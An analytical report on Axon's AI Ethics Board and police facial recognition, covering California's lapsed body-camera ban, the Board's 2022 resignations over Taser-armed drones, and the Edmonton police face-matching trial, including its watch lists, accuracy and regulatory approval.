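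Attempts to extend the ban failed. According to ACLU California Action, SB 1038, a bill by Senator Steven Bradford, would have made the ban permanent, but it did not pass and the ban expired. A 2023 bill, AB 1034, would have restored the ban for ten years, which a committee cut to three in case the technology improved. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023), more than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it.

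The bill's supporters cited Axon's 2019 decision in its proposed findings. The committee's staff also cited a 2020 dissertation from Purdue University, which found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. The Board's report had included no such measurement. According to the dissertation, better cameras and software might solve this problem. The committee's staff were more doubtful, because officers will keep moving and the cameras' wide-angle lenses distort faces.

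Legislators later replaced the contents of AB 1034 with an unrelated measure, and ACLU California Action's *The Freedom from Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* (2024) lists the original proposal as dead. Wu's *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition* (2023) reported that part of the difficulty was disagreement among Democrats over whether to ban police facial recognition or regulate it. Ting switched to proposing regulation in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 642* (2023), which failed in February 2024.

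Another bill on police use of the technology, AB 1814, died in a Senate committee that August. In *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, the ACLU's Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) argued that the bill would have approved facial recognition while pretending to restrain it, and called for a ban instead. California appears to have passed neither measure since, so it has no statewide ban on facial recognition on police body cameras.

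## From the 2022 resignations to the Edmonton trial of facial recognition

California's ban lapsed on 1 January 2023. By then, the Board had broken up in a dispute over a different product. In December 2025, Axon began testing face matching on police body cameras in Canada.

### Licence plates and a social media tool

After facial recognition, the Board took up automated licence plate readers, cameras that read and record number plates, because Axon had announced plans to make them. The Board considered these readers very widely used and badly under-regulated, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. It also saw that police use could rise dramatically, according to The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market*. The Board made 15 recommendations for keeping the benefits while reducing the social harms, but did not ask Axon to stay out of the market.

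In their resignation statement, Friedman and colleagues claimed several successes besides facial recognition. They wrote that Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting social media data, promoted legislation on licence plate readers and set up a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders. The withdrawal of the social media tool is better evidence of the Board's influence, because the tool seems to have been an actual product, whereas Axon had already paused on facial recognition.

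### The Taser drone

The Board then spent more than a year considering Project ION, Axon's plan for a Taser that police could attach to drones or robots. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun.

According to the Policing Project's summary of the former members' report, the majority accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards. They voted no because some police agencies do not enforce their own policies or hold officers to account, and because police had already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint. A literature review for the Board had found mixed evidence on how Tasers affect the use of force. The Board also specified that if Axon went ahead, the drone must never fire autonomously, officers must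 first try to de-escalate, and an agency must get legislative approval before using it.

On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with cameras that streamed in real time. The Board had never considered this use. Friedman says in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the Board.

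Nine members resigned on 6 June, and the resignation statement lists nine names. The Associated Press later counted Friedman and seven others, while some researchers have written that nine of eleven members left. The 8–4 vote shows that the Board then had twelve members. The confusion may have arisen because the Board had eleven members in 2019 and eight members voted against the pilot.

The nine objected that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and that the new plan relied on the persistent surveillance they had warned against for years. They might not have resigned just over losing the argument about the pilot, since they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before.

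Axon halted the project. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman replied that even on its own best timeline, Axon could not have produced anything for a couple of years, so there was no reason to jump ahead. Friedman's argument was stronger, since a product that far off left plenty of time for a meeting.

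The resignations and public outcry stopped the plan after the Board's vote had failed to, but only temporarily. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads" in the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for the military and police. That September it was not selling a Taser drone but was still exploring the idea.

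In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) cited Axon's Board and Google's short-lived council as failures that show how hard such bodies are to design. They divided the problem into five choices: a board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. They argued that a board's effect on product releases depends partly on its expertise, its resources and whether its decisions are binding. Axon's Board had expert members and a professional staff, so on this account its main weakness was that Smith could ignore it. They also pointed out that public principles let outsiders hold a company to account. Axon's principles did this to some extent, because the departing members could name the commitment Axon had broken.

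### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

In September 2022 Axon announced a replacement for the Board, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it. A year after the council's launch, Axon's website did not include its operating principles or any reports from it, and the company declined to make members available for interviews. Axon also appeared to have removed the old Board's reports from its site, though the Policing Project kept copies on its own site.

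Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council examines a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon published a year-end report for 2023. For 2024 it replaced that report with a broader Responsible Innovation Report, which it described as covering both the council and its own Community Impact Team. The old Board had published its findings under its own name, so readers could easily tell its advice from Axon's account of it.

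The council's membership is closer than the Board's was to what the civil rights coalition demanded in 2018. Its American and British members have included two men who had been to prison and now work on criminal justice reform, a mother who lost her son to gun violence, and several youth and community workers. The coalition had wanted people like these at the centre of the process. Outsiders see little of what these members advise, so their influence is hard to judge.

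### How the Edmonton trial worked

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in the Canadian city of Edmonton announced the first trial of face matching on Axon's body cameras. The trial began the next day with up to 50 officers and was due to last until the end of the month.

The system worked in what the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called "Silent Mode":

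1. An officer on an investigation or answering a call switched the camera to active recording, and face matching started automatically.
2. The system compared the faces of people within 13 feet (about four metres) with police mugshots.
3. The officer received no alert.
4. Officers with training in facial recognition later reviewed the possible matches at the station.

The system deleted images that matched nobody, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The police planned to delete the remaining stills after the test but keep the original video under their usual rules.

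The trial used two watch lists. One listed 6,341 people with a police "flag or caution" for reasons such as violence, weapons or escape risk, and the other added 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The trial ran only in daylight.

Axon did not make the matching software and would not name the supplier. In April 2026, CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* identified it as Corsight AI, whose technology has reportedly been used for mass surveillance in Gaza. A "critical fault" also prevented matching for a week during the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that the police asked for three more weeks in January, but that it is unclear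 whether they got them.

### Why Axon resumed

On the day of the announcement, Smith argued that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", that oversight frameworks were clearer and that police still wanted it. He wrote that facial recognition was already in phones, airports and stadiums, so the question was how to make it useful while limiting mistakes and intrusion. He called the trial "early-stage field research", not a launch, and said Axon would apply what it learned to later evaluations, including some in the United States.

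Axon's 2019 promise covered only commercialisation, so a research trial does not break its wording, but it goes against the Board's advice. Axon had also said in 2019 that it would wait for the Board to deliberate, but by 2025 the Board was gone. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, without saying what the council had advised. He presented the 2019 pause as Axon's own decision and did not mention the Board.

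In 2019 Law Officer expressed concern that competitors would take Axon's place if it held back on facial recognition. By the time of the trial, Motorola, Axon's closest rival, said it could put facial recognition on body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. It did not rule out doing so later. Competition from Motorola therefore does little to explain why Axon began the trial when it did.

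EFF called the trial alarming and repeated that police must not put facial recognition on body cameras, even if they use it elsewhere. It warned that police could quickly identify protesters, and that Axon could connect face matching to its other products, including drones and Fusus, a platform that combines live video from many cameras. Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, objected that the cameras would now watch the public instead of the police. Privacy International had raised the same objection in 2019. Alberta had required all its police agencies to adopt body cameras in 2023, partly to increase transparency.

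Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea," but he wanted transparency, scientific testing and a debate among local legislators first. His objections follow the six conclusions the Board reached in 2019, which are a useful standard for judging the trial.

### Reliability and error rates

The Board had found face matching too unreliable for body cameras. Smith gave no figures showing that this had changed, and Friedman called on Axon to disclose its evaluations. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect every such system and can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people.

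The evidence on Corsight's software is mixed. Essex Police in England paused its use of the company's live facial recognition after an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution gave Corsight a mark of trust after an independent assessment.

A much larger trial in Western Australia suggests that live face matching can now produce few false alarms, at least with cameras on or near police vehicles. Police there scanned 1,380,882 faces in the five months to the end of October 2026 and reported 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The police calculated an error rate of 0.00065% by dividing the incorrect alerts by all the faces scanned, a calculation that Civil Liberties Australia disputes.

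The share of alerts that are wrong is a more useful figure. Besides the arrests, the police counted 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these 278 outcomes came from a separate alert, about 3% of alerts were wrong. This is a rough estimate from the police's own numbers, and it leaves out people on the watchlist whom the system missed. It looks far better than the results of the earlier London trials, but it may not hold for body cameras, because a camera on an officer's chest moves much more than one on a parked car.

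Smith's position on how to balance false positives against false negatives was close to the Board's. He wrote that Axon would tune the system to very rarely identify the wrong person, even if it sometimes missed someone on the list. That tuning suits a list of supposedly dangerous people better than a search for missing people, which Smith named as another purpose.

Edmonton's long watch list makes a low false positive rate harder to achieve. Under the formula NIST gave in 2019, keeping false positives to 0.1% of searches against 7,065 people would allow only about one false match in seven million comparisons.

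Silent Mode was a safeguard because no false match could alarm an armed officer in the street. It also let reviewers count false positives. Counting false negatives is more work because someone has to watch the video and recognise the listed people the software missed. Daylight testing could not show how well the cameras work at night.

### Who is on the list

The Board had refused to endorse a system that police could customise freely. Under Axon's principles, each agency sets its own list, though it must have clear processes for adding people and keeping them on it. Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, said the company wanted the trial to target "folks with serious offenses". But about 90% of the people on Edmonton's lists were there because of flags and cautions, which the police said came from "previous interactions", rather than a serious warrant. The two lists together held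 roughly one name for every 150 residents in a city of more than a million people.

The system did come close to the Board's Snapchat model, because it deleted images that matched nobody. Deleting them keeps passers-by out of a new database of faces, but it does not limit whom the police can look for.

The Board had also insisted that any assessment consider how policing works in practice. A list drawn from past encounters will reflect whom officers have chosen to stop and record, even if the software is accurate. Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, described the police's relationship with Indigenous and Black residents as sometimes "frosty", particularly after officers fatally shot a member of the South Sudanese community in 2024.

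Biometric Update described the trial as "operator-initiated" facial recognition because officers had to start recording. The term overstates their control, since they chose only to record an incident and the software then searched for everyone within range, including bystanders. The Board had imagined a stronger control, with a stated reason or a supervisor's approval for each scan.

### Evidence of a benefit

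The Board wanted evidence of a real problem and its scale before a company developed anything. The Edmonton police hoped the cameras would make officers safer by warning them about dangerous people nearby, so that they could call for help. The police planned to evaluate the safety benefits after the trial. Smith cited police leaders who called facial recognition a "game-changer" for investigations, and a Pew Research Center survey in which 78% of American adults believed it could help find missing people. This evidence shows that people expect benefits, but it doesn't show that the benefits exist.

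Because officers received no alerts in Silent Mode, the police could learn how often a warning would have been correct, but not whether it would have made anyone safer. They also could not test the civil rights coalition's 2018 warning that an alert might make an officer more likely to use force. Measuring either effect would require a trial with live alerts, which would expose the public to the risk that Silent Mode avoided.

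### Who approved the trial

The Board had also concluded that no jurisdiction should adopt facial recognition without an open, democratic process. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the commission had no objections because the project would only test the concept and collect data for further assessment. The public heard about the trial one day before it started.

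The office of Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said it received the police's privacy impact assessment only on the afternoon the trial was announced, according to Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The office warned that the trial might end before it finished its review.

The police argued that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for feedback on it. McLeod replied that "there is no exception in the act for pilots", according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because even if the police did not have to wait, that would not make the scanning itself lawful. An assessment that arrives the day before a trial also gives the regulator almost no chance to change the trial.

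Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed. Robertson called the trial probably the "most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). In their own assessment, the police acknowledged that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms limits the collection of biometric data, but concluded that body cameras could lawfully use facial recognition under strict controls.

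A provincial government spokesperson told Global News that police services decide for themselves "whether and how to test or use new technologies", within existing privacy, criminal and constitutional law (*'Need to do things differently'*, 2026). Friedman thought the decision should not be made by police agencies alone, "and certainly not by vendors".

### After the trial

The police had said the commission and a committee of police chiefs would use the results to consider further tests in 2026. In April, Henderson still expected the police to report on the trial before taking further action.

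On 24 October 2026, Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, 20% more battery life than the previous model and better video in low light. The longer battery life eases a limit on continuous face scanning that the Board had expected to be temporary. A Pro version has an extra lens for reading driving licences and checking for warrants within seconds, and Axon says it will gain more AI features over time. The announcement does not mention facial recognition.
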